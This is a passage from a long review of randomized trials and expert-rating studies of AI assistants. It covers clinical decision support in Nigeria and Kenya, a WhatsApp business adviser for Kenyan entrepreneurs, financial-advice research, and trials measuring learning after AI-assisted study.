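The study covered 660 visits, 21 health workers and eight physicians. In the first weeks, an error in the records software meant that the physicians always saw the unassisted plan first, as plan A. The order mattered because they tended to judge the first plan more harshly. The researchers had corrected the error by 25 February and excluded the earlier visits from their analysis of the ratings. That cut the blinded sample to 491 visits, about 450 of which had usable ratings. They kept all 660 for comparisons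 that did not rely on the physicians' opinions.

In response to the feedback, the health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. They reported a mistake by the model after only 0.5% of visits, but reporting one required a written explanation. In an exit survey that asked for no explanation, 10 of 18 workers agreed that the feedback had contained errors.

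The examining physicians saw much less improvement. They found something wrong with 64% of the unassisted plans. The rate for assisted plans was 0.9 percentage points lower, with a plausible range from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. Slightly fewer assisted plans left out a medicine or instruction the patient needed, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. In about half of all cases, they judged the two plans equally harmful.

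A second check compared the workers' plans with the physicians' own. Before the feedback, 81% of the workers' plans included a prescription that the physician's plan did not, and 66% omitted one that the physician's plan included. After the feedback, both figures fell by little more than one percentage point.

Laboratory tests provided a third check, which did not depend on anyone's opinion. Staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered one. After the feedback, the workers ordered fewer malaria tests, and nearly all the tests they dropped would have been negative. But they added 27 anemia tests, which found one case, and 15 urine tests, which also found one. Testing 27 patients at random would have found about three cases of anemia, so there was no sign that the model picked out the right patients, though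 the numbers are too small to show that it did worse than chance. The share of patients whose planned treatment did not fit their test results barely changed. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria was rare, so the tests could not show whether the assistant helps when malaria is more common.

For the fourth check, three academic physicians reviewed the records of 59 patients, with two rating each case. The table shows how the feedback changed their ratings and those of the examining physicians for the same 59 patients.

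| Effect of the assistant | Academic physicians | Examining physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | 15.8 points lower | 3.6 points lower (null result) |
| Plans risking short-term harm | 12.5 points lower | 5.0 points lower (null result) |
| Plans risking long-term harm | 8.4 points lower | 6.5 points lower (null result) |
| How often the doctor thought the assisted plan less harmful, compared with the unassisted one | 25.4 points more often | 7.1 points less often (null result) |

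### Why the doctors disagreed

There is only weak evidence that good writing fooled the academic physicians. Their estimate for long-term harm was close to the examining physicians' estimate, which was less certain, partly because only one examining physician rated each patient. The two groups differed most on which plan was better overall. The 59 patients were also far from typical, because the researchers had chosen cases where the examining physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently.

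Besides the health worker's notes, the academic physicians could read the examining physician's notes and all the test results, so they could see much of what the worker had missed.

Abaluck and colleagues trace the disagreement mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. In one example, the model's first recommendation for a patient with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107 is to address the blood pressure. An academic physician might credit that advice with preventing a stroke years later. A physician who had met the patient might doubt that someone who came in about a sore leg would keep taking blood pressure tablets. Either physician could be right, and following patients for several years could settle the question, but not in this study, because no patient was treated according to an assisted plan.

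The researchers tried to tie the ratings to outcomes by giving the physicians a scale marked with known medical mistakes and the estimated loss of healthy life from each. The loss is about 5 hours for giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic, 11 weeks for leaving malaria untreated, and 28 years for giving the wrong antibiotics in septic shock. The physicians placed each plan somewhere between two of these mistakes. By this measure, the average unassisted plan had an estimated loss of about 1,000 hours of healthy life, or six weeks. The assistant reduced the loss by 147 hours, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 840 hours to an increase of 545. A few grave errors dominate the average, so 450 patients were too few to estimate it precisely. The scale still depends on opinion, but it stops a forgotten instruction to rest from counting as much as a fatal mistake.

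The doctors also agreed most about grave errors. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the examining physician and the two academic reviewers was only 0.06 and 0.03 on whether a plan risked short-term harm, but 0.35 and 0.55 on whether it was among the most harmful plans.

### Better notes without better care

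Notes can omit symptoms that the health worker never asked about, which is a general problem with judging care from them, even if this explains only part of the Kano result. If a worker never asks about chest pain and records a case of indigestion, a reader sees a clear note and a plan that fits it. A physician who asks the patient would hear about the chest pain and see that the plan is dangerous. An assistant that makes the note fuller and more consistent will raise the reader's rating, but the chest pain will still be missing unless the assistant gets the worker to ask.

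Notes can also describe care that never took place. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient visits. When the physicians recorded asking about symptoms in a body system, the observers could confirm it only 38.5% of the time. They could confirm 53.2% of the recorded physical examinations. The observers may have missed some quick examinations, but probably not all of the unconfirmed ones.

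Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, had actors pose as patients and secretly record 217 visits to primary care practices in New Jersey. The clinicians had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors. About 18% of the tasks the researchers checked appeared in the notes but not on the recordings. This share fell to 16% after the clinicians received feedback on their performance.

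Notes are also incomplete. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, describes a comparison with audio recordings in which the notes included 83% of the blood pressure measurements but only 31% of the advice on smoking that clinicians had given. An assistant that gets clinicians to write down more of what they already do could therefore raise their ratings without changing their care. Record review still has some use. *Quality of care in integrated community case management services in Bugoye, Uganda* cites earlier research in which record review and direct observation of village health workers gave broadly similar results, though record review overestimated performance on some measures.

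Abaluck and colleagues tested how much missing information mattered in Kano. They replaced each worker's description of the patient with the physician's and had the model redo its feedback. Its advice on laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's decisions, but its advice on prescriptions hardly changed. Incomplete notes were only part of the problem, because the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

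The workers did little to filter the model's advice. They followed about a third of its suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all its suggestions.

### The quality study at Penda

The best-known favourable result from expert ratings comes from Penda's clinics in Kenya, where Agweyu and colleagues later ran their randomized trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics over eleven weeks in early 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult.

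A panel of 108 physicians, 29 from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. In the main study period, which followed a month of getting used to the tool, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) among clinicians with the assistant. The largest drop, 32%, was in errors in taking the patient's history, which is also where more thorough notes would improve the ratings most. Clinicians with the assistant wrote notes about a fifth longer by the end of the study. They also spent about three minutes longer on each visit, so some of the improvement may well have been real.

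The physicians often disagreed. For the visits that two physicians rated, kappa on whether there had been an error ranged from 0.22 to 0.29. Such disagreement makes an effect harder to detect but does not by itself favour either group. If the physicians shared a preference for fuller notes, their ratings would favour whichever group had them, and adding more raters would not remove that bias.

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. The models' ratings showed a bigger improvement than the physicians' ratings did, with treatment errors falling by 19% and 22%. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because AI Consult, itself built on an OpenAI model, had already been prompting clinicians to write notes that such a model would rate highly. Developers who replace human experts with a model to save money could make this bias worse.

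Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached fewer than 40% of them. Of those reached, 3.8% in the assistant group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' own reactions can also mislead, because a patient may be glad to get an antibiotic that an expert can recognize as unnecessary. In the calls, patients who had received a medicine that the physicians considered inappropriate were less likely to go elsewhere for care than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), probably because they were satisfied with having been given something to take.

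The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues found better-rated notes but no clear fall in treatment failure. This is consistent with the earlier ratings, because even if 13% fewer treatment errors led to 13% fewer treatment failures, the trial was probably too small to detect it.

The trial shows that preventing an error does not always spare a patient harm. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult could prevent about 29,000 treatment errors a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. But treatment failed within 14 days for only about 2% of patients in the trial, which would be roughly 8,000 failures a year at 400,000 visits. Most of the 29,000 errors would therefore not have led to a failure in that time. Some, such as untreated high blood pressure, may do harm later, but neither study followed patients long enough to find out.

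OpenAI funded the quality study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked there.

### Clinicians and users rating the same conversations

In both of these studies, the assistant advised a health worker. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested one that patients used themselves to prepare for a doctor's appointment. The Google researchers randomly assigned 5,960 adults in the United States to an ordinary chatbot or to one of two chatbots that followed a set procedure. These two asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect, answered health questions, suggested topics to raise and wrote a summary. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model.

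Most of the 5,960 people randomly assigned never started a conversation. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 866 conversations with 802 people, 13% of those assigned. Losing so many people may have made the groups less alike, and those with the structured chatbot were indeed more often preparing to see a specialist (35% against 23%).

Three primary care clinicians reviewed 272 completed conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They rated 67% of the structured conversations as comprehensive at every step, compared with 51% of the ordinary ones. They rated both kinds highly for safety, with no clear difference. In surveys after 460 conversations, people who had used the structured chatbot were more satisfied, and 74% of them felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57% of the others.

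Blinding does not fix one weakness in the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians scored each conversation on the same five steps that the structured chatbot was instructed to follow, while the ordinary chatbot was instructed to do only one of them, writing the summary. The structured chatbot was therefore likely to score higher for completeness, and that score does not show whether covering all five steps leads to a better appointment.

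Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between users' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, and they conclude that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. That may be true, but this is modest evidence for it. The researchers were testing for a correlation above 0.3, so they could have missed a weaker one. Clinicians rated most conversations highly, which left little variation for users' ratings to match. Users and clinicians also preferred the same chatbot.

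The researchers surveyed people again after 14 days to find out what happened at their appointments. Only 59 of those who replied had seen a clinician by then, 13 of them from the ordinary chatbot's group. About 70% in each group had raised the topics they had prepared. The sample is too small to show whether either chatbot improved the visit.

### When expert judgement can serve

Experts are most useful when they do not know which cases involved the assistant. Removing the label may not be enough, since the style of a note can suggest that an assistant was used. When the Kano physicians guessed which plan was assisted, they were right 58% of the time, and they tended to prefer the plan they believed was assisted. Abaluck and colleagues found that this hardly affected their results, but they could check only because they had asked the physicians to guess. Any study of this kind could ask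 its experts to do the same.

Experts also need a source for the facts of the case other than the assistant or its user. In medicine, this could be a second examination or a laboratory test. When people use an assistant directly, the transcript records everything it told them, but only what they chose to type about their situation. A lawyer judging an assistant's advice to a tenant would need to see the lease and the landlord's letters.

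Even well-informed expert ratings may not predict outcomes, so they need to be checked against them. Results from psychotherapy research are mixed. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* reports no association between ratings of therapists' competence and how much their patients improved. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* reports that, in one specialised treatment, patients improved more with therapists who scored higher on skills such as pacing a session. However, improvement in that study was a clinician's overall impression, which is also an expert judgement.

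Researchers can do this kind of check on a sample. Suppose lawyers rate an assistant's advice to several thousand tenants facing eviction, and researchers look up the court records of a random sample six months later. If 20% of the tenants who got poorly rated advice had lost their homes, compared with 10% of those who got well-rated advice, a sample with about 200 tenants in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The sample has to be random, unlike the 59 cases in Kano.

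The ratings could still predict evictions even if the advice made no difference, much as extra heartbeats predicted deaths in CAST. Well-organised tenants may describe their problem more clearly and so get better advice, but keep their homes because they are well organised. To rule this out, the researchers would have to randomly assign tenants to different versions of the assistant and see whether the higher-rated version led to fewer evictions.

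Experts can also judge events that have already happened, which depends less on prediction. In the Penda trial, for example, family doctors decided which events counted as treatment failures. This approach takes as long as any other follow-up, so it loses the speed that makes expert ratings attractive.

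## Trials that measure profits and other financial outcomes

A shopkeeper who follows bad advice loses money even if an expert would have missed the mistake, so profit is less subject to the problems of expert ratings. It is also a practical measure when people use an assistant on their own, for whatever problems they choose. In the best-known trial of this kind, run in Kenya in 2023, owners who were already struggling had a loss that did not show in the average result.

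### A business adviser on WhatsApp

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners through a Facebook advertisement that did not mention AI. The owners ran businesses such as food stalls, clothes shops and poultry farms. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

The researchers randomly chose 322 of them to get access to an adviser on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one of them. For example, when a milk seller was losing customers after passing on a supplier's price rise, the adviser's suggestions included smaller portions and bulk discounts. The seller later asked what else to stock, and the suggestions included yogurt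 and cheese, but the seller eventually wrote back that the yogurt hadn't worked.

The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The researchers expected hardly anyone to read them, and only one owner mentioned a guide when describing changes to their business. The guides served as a placebo, so both groups were offered help and had similar reasons to report good news.

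The study lasted about five months, but the owners only got the adviser after the third of seven surveys, in August, so the follow-up was about two months. In each survey, owners reported their sales and profits for the past week and the past month, and the researchers combined the four figures into a single score. Nearly all owners (97%) completed all four later surveys.

On average, the adviser had no clear effect. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.05 SD, or 3% to 4% of profits and revenue, with an interval of -0.06 to 0.16 SD. The interval includes both a small loss and a gain about as large as the 10% rise in profits that training by people typically produces.

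The results differed between owners who had been above and below the median before the trial. In the version published in *Management Science*, Otis and colleagues report that the adviser made the lower half do nearly 10% worse, while the upper half "may have benefited by over 15%". The evidence for the loss is stronger, even though the loss is smaller, because successful owners' earnings varied much more. After a correction for testing several effects, a loss this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the adviser made no difference, and a gain this large about 9% of the time. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers omit the "may have" and say that the adviser boosted the stronger businesses by 15%.

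The harm was not visible in the usage data. Among owners who used the adviser, those in the lower half sent it an average of 19 messages, compared with 16 in the upper half. A company that judged the product by usage would have thought it was serving the struggling owners at least as well as the others.

### Two explanations for the losses

The estimates changed somewhat between drafts. In their first draft, from December 2023, Otis and colleagues estimated the gain for the upper half at just over 20%. By February 2024 the estimate was just over 15%, and it has stayed about the same since. The estimated loss for the lower half has ranged between 8% and 10%, and the gap between the two halves has shrunk from 0.27 SD in the 2024 drafts to just over 0.20 SD in the published version.

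The explanation changed more between drafts than the results did. In the early drafts, the researchers argue that struggling owners lost money because they asked for help with harder problems. One owner, for example, wrote that low demand was bankrupting their shop, while another had 20,000 shillings to spend on expanding. For the February draft, the researchers scored each question by whether its wording was closer to that of a business in deep trouble or one with few worries. Owners in the lower half asked questions that scored as somewhat more troubled, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

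In a later draft from 2024, Otis and colleagues drop this account. They sorted the questions into ten topics and found a similar mix in both halves. They also trained a model to predict which half an owner belonged to, and it did no better than chance with either the owner's questions or the adviser's replies. The researchers now think the difference came from which suggestions the owners acted on.

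The evidence comes from owners' survey descriptions of changes to their businesses. Among owners in the lower half, 41% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised this share by 12 percentage points. It had no such effect in the upper half, where owners were more likely to credit the adviser and to describe unusual changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or using a new detergent at a car wash. Discounts and advertising cost money, so they reduce profit unless they bring in enough new customers.

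This account is plausible but not proven. In the upper half, 55% of owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, so the adviser only brought struggling owners up to about the rate at which successful ones were already doing these things. Discounts can't be bad for every business, but they may be bad for one with little margin to give away. If so, the older explanation is still partly right, because an owner in trouble may offer a discount because the problem is hard. A model couldn't tell the two groups' questions apart, but that is also weak evidence that the questions were equally difficult.

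Random assignment shows that the adviser changed what struggling owners did and that they earned less, but not that they earned less because of the discounts. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some owners a version of the adviser that asks about margins before it suggests a price cut.

### Naming the groups in advance

Even if the adviser had affected every owner equally, about one in twenty comparisons between groups, such as older and younger owners or farmers and shopkeepers, would look significant by chance under the usual standard. Researchers who made enough comparisons would eventually find a difference. A subgroup result is therefore much more convincing if the researchers said beforehand which groups they would compare.

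Otis and colleagues registered their plan on 21 August 2023, about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first follow-up survey. The plan named three comparisons, by earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only earlier performance made a clear difference, and the difference held after correction for the three tests. Earlier studies of AI at work, on tasks such as writing and customer support, had found the largest gains among the weakest workers. The Kenyan trial found the opposite pattern, so the researchers are unlikely to have gone looking for it.

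The plan let the researchers choose among four versions of the performance score, which differed in how they treated extreme values and in whether they used shillings or a scale similar to a logarithm. The main results use shillings. The results on the logarithm-like scale were the weakest, which the researchers attribute to the huge weight it gives to any business that reports earning nothing. That is a good reason to prefer shillings, but someone who prefers the other scale would be less sure of the finding.

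Trials of assistants should therefore report results for the people most likely to be harmed, as well as the average. It isn't always obvious who these people are. In the Mindsurf trial in Mexico, the women who began in the worst mental health gained the most, while in Kenya the owners who began with the weakest businesses lost. Researchers also have to measure participants before they get the assistant, as the three early surveys did here, and recruit many more of them. Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size.

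### Startups that already had AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a larger effect on business results, but its experiment compared 515 young companies that all had AI. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every firm received credits to pay for AI models, access to the leading ones and technical training. The researchers randomly chose some of the firms to study how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. The rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

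The firms were taking part in a start-up programme run by the business school INSEAD, and the follow-up lasted about ten weeks. The workshops took an hour a week, according to Buteau's summary of the paper, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. One case study described a company that had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers, instead of using AI only to draft the reminder emails.

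Firms that studied these cases found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other group. Their founders also said they wanted 39.5% less outside investment, but this figure doesn't measure what they raised or spent.

The revenue figure is an average, so the typical firm may not have nearly doubled its sales. Only about a third of the firms had any revenue at the start, and the gains were largest among the top tenth. One company went from nothing to $40,000 during the programme. When many firms earn little or nothing, a few contracts of that size can raise the average a lot. The effect on winning customers is easier to trust because each firm counts only once.

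The gains were concentrated among firms that finished at the top, whereas the Kenyan pattern depended on where firms began. *The Mapping Problem*, a detailed blog post about the paper, notes that firms with more customers or revenue at the start did not benefit more than others. The effect on winning customers was somewhat stronger among firms that started with none.

Because both groups had AI, the experiment can't show the effect of access to it. It shows that knowing how to use an assistant can greatly affect people's results, at least for ambitious founders over ten weeks. Even this is a little uncertain, because the treatment combined knowledge with encouragement, according to the registration (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*). Some of the lessons may also have been good business advice even for firms that carried them out without AI.

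### Savings, debts and investments

Far more people manage a household budget than run a company. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys in which more than half of adults in the United States and Britain said they had used a language model for personal financial guidance. But no randomized trial seems to have reported how such advice affects people's actual savings, debts or investments.

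Choukhmane and colleagues used a simulation instead of a trial. According to MIT Sloan, they asked 1,000 adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing, and gave those requests to recent models from OpenAI and Google. They then calculated what would happen to simulated people who followed the advice from age 22 to 89. This method estimates lifetime outcomes without the decades of waiting a trial would need. But real people don't follow all the advice they get, as the Kano study showed, and the Kenyan owners' results may have depended on which suggestions they chose.

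Researchers have run randomized experiments with older kinds of automated advice. In *Improving Household Debt Management with RoboAdvice*, participants made better loan repayment choices when they had free advice from an algorithm. However, they made these choices within the experiment. The advice barely improved the choices they made later without it, and people who had made every choice alone learned the most.

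*The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education*, a registry entry, describes the experiment that comes closest to a trial with real balances. The experiment covers about 70 sections of personal finance courses at two large public universities in the United States. For students who consent, the researchers plan to obtain credit-bureau records, which show missed payments, new borrowing and how much of their available credit people are using. The experiment tests a way of teaching, so it will not directly show what happens to someone who asks a chatbot whether to refinance a loan.

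Trials without AI show that researchers can obtain real financial data. In *Disparities in Financial Literacy, Pension Planning, and Saving Behavior*, Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2022) gave people a digital overview of their pension claims and found in bank data that their savings rose on average.

These trials also show why measuring only one balance is not enough. In *Do Savings Nudges Cause Borrowing*, Medina and Pagel (2023) note that people who save more may be borrowing on credit cards to do it, which would leave them worse off, so they used both bank account and credit card records to study an experiment at Banorte, a Mexican bank. In a savings experiment in Chile, by contrast, Banerjee, Martínez and Puentes (2026) found that monthly reminders could lower both people's account balances and their debts. The reminders would look like a failure if judged by savings alone,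 but using savings to pay off an expensive loan is often sensible.

### How good an endpoint money is

The main advantage of financial outcomes is that they are measured in the same unit for a milk seller and a software company, so researchers can compare and add up effects on very different businesses.

Profit is a very noisy measure. In the follow-up surveys from Otis and colleagues' Kenyan trial, owners without the AI adviser reported average monthly profits of about 25,700 shillings, with a standard deviation of 27,900. With that much variation, a trial that surveyed each owner once would need about 1,900 owners in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in profit. Otis and colleagues had about 320 in each group, and partly made up for the smaller sample by surveying owners repeatedly and adjusting for their earlier results.

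In both business experiments, the figures came largely from the owners or founders. An assistant could change these reports without changing the business. For example, an owner who starts keeping proper records may notice costs that used to go uncounted and report a lower profit. This probably doesn't explain the losses in Kenya, because the adviser had no clear effect on a set of management practices that included record-keeping. Bank or tax records, where they exist, would show whether profits had really changed, but many small businesses deal in cash.

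Profit also doesn't reflect how much the owner worked to earn it. The Kenyan survey asked for profit before subtracting any pay the owners had taken for themselves, so an owner who worked twice as many hours for 10% more profit would count as a success.

A business's profit doesn't measure the effects on its competitors and customers. A food stall can raise its profit by taking customers from the stall next door, or lower it by cutting prices, which saves its customers money. The Kenyan owners were scattered across a country of more than 50 million people, so few of them were likely to be competing with each other, but the researchers acknowledge that rivals outside the study may have gained or lost. They also note that if most businesses had such an adviser, price competition could lower profits for all of them. Researchers could measure these effects by giving the adviser to every shop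 in some randomly chosen towns and to none in others, then comparing the towns' total profits and the prices their customers paid.

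## Trials that test people's skills without the assistant

A shopkeeper whose profits rise with an AI adviser may have become better at running a shop, or may only be following good suggestions. Researchers can find out which by taking the assistant away. In most of the trials below, one group worked or studied with an assistant and another without, and then everyone took the same test alone. The test score is objective, so an assistant can't raise it by being pleasant. At a Turkish high school, students who practised with a chatbot scored about 50% higher on the practice problems than students without one, but then did worse on the exam.

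### Maths lessons in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students did practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

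The groups differed only in how they practiced. Some classes had their textbook and notes, others also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third group had a tutoring version of that chatbot. Teachers supplied correct solutions and common mistakes for the tutoring version, which was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

On the practice problems, students with only their books scored 28%, those with the plain chatbot about 42%, and those with the tutoring version about 65%. On the exam, the books-only group scored 32%. Students who had used the plain chatbot scored about 5 percentage points (17%) lower, and those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the books-only group.

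Students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutoring version thought they had done better on the exam, though they hadn't. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the plain chatbot's harm and shown a false benefit from the tutoring version.

GPT-4 answered these problems correctly only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" But exam scores were not clearly lower on the topics where its reasoning failed most often, so wrong answers probably weren't the main cause. The researchers think students copied answers instead of working them out. The tutoring version both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, so comparing the two chatbots can't completely separate these explanations.

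### Fractions and reading after a short session

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. Participants solved a series of fraction or reading problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and tested everyone on three more problems, which they had to attempt alone. Each session, including the test, took about 13 to 15 minutes.

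Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so someone who was unsure lost nothing by guessing. The researchers therefore treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
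| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (null result) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check with the assistant's answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group than in the comparison group. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test given before anyone had the assistant. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples, which they removed when the AI group lost the assistant. The gap between the groups in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment.

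In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this gap is not strong evidence that asking for hints helped. Those who reported not using it at all solved 89%, well above the 77% in the comparison group, which had no assistant. Most likely, more able or motivated people chose not to use it, and a similar difference could explain part of the advantage of those who asked for hints.

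People are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The comparison group had warmed up by solving a series of problems on their own, while many in the AI group had mostly copied answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. Another possibility is that people wanted to finish once they lost a useful tool, since they were paid a flat fee. A longer test could help distinguish these explanations, because the effect of a missing warm-up should fade after a few more problems.

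### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 people who programmed in Python every week. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a research fellow, reported that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably good practice.

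The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average than the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Newer coding agents need much less of this back-and-forth, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to cause a greater loss of knowledge.

Again, the outcome varied with how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it scored 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach.

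Unlike the Turkish students, the programmers had some sense of how much they had learned, since those without AI rated their learning higher.

### An experiment in which students learned more

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result from 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and about 70% of that half did.

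On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. Cheating may explain some of this, because more of the AI group admitted breaking the test rules. Leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group was still 4 points ahead, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

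The results most likely differ because the assistant took over different work. In Turkey and in the fraction experiments, it could do exactly what the later test required. At Middlebury, the tests covered facts and concepts, and students used the AI most often to explain them. Those allowed to use AI spent a little less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. About 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, had it do the work for them. Graders rated these students' first essays far above the comparison group's, but the advantage had vanished a week later, when these students wrote without AI.

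The 35-minute limit also matters because most students used all of it, with or without AI, whereas a student at home could let ChatGPT write the essay and stop. Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

Trials don't usually find harm, though. Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 SD (interval 0.08 to 0.29), but many of those studies tested specially designed tutors. *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found no overall effect on an unaided exam among 572 people.

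Students who had not used AI in the Middlebury experiment guessed that it would have raised their score a week later by 25 points, more than six times the measured effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was close.

### School trials that lasted longer

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest randomized trial so far, which followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The students used Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy, in daily remedial maths sessions. Khanmigo coached them without giving them answers. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about as much as earlier research had found for Khan Academy's exercises without AI, so the tutor may have added little.

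Many students barely used the tutor. The median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake. Chalkbeat reports that many messages were off-topic or were attempts to get the answer. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded Khan Academy but had no part in the trial, prefers a larger figure of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. A school deciding whether to adopt the tutor should expect an effect closer to the smaller figure, because it can't count on students taking part so actively.

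Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei, reported in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. All the students had the same AI tutor. For half of them, software chose the difficulty of each exercise, judging their progress partly from their conversations with the tutor. The other half did the exercises in a fixed order. The first group scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without AI. This result is useful for choosing exercises, but because every student had the tutor, it can't show whether having the tutor was better than having no AI. The analysis covers only 770 of the 1,047 students, though the researchers found no clear difference in attrition between the groups.

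*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google's LearnLM Team and its partner Fab AI, describes a shorter trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers used Guided Learning, a teaching mode of Google's Gemini assistant, in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Maths results improved by 0.26 standard deviations, a large gain for such a short period, but Google was testing its own product.

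| Trial | Comparator | From first use to test | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second fraction experiment | No AI | About 15 minutes | 0.20 SD lower |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | No AI | About 13 minutes | 0.42 SD lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | No AI | Under an hour | 0.74 SD lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Books and notes | Same 90-minute session | About 0.2 SD lower |
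| Contractor and Reyes | No AI | One week | 0.21 SD higher (null result) |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Classes without the tool | 8 weeks | 0.26 SD higher |
| Chung and colleagues | Same tutor, fixed exercises | 5 months | 0.15 SD higher |
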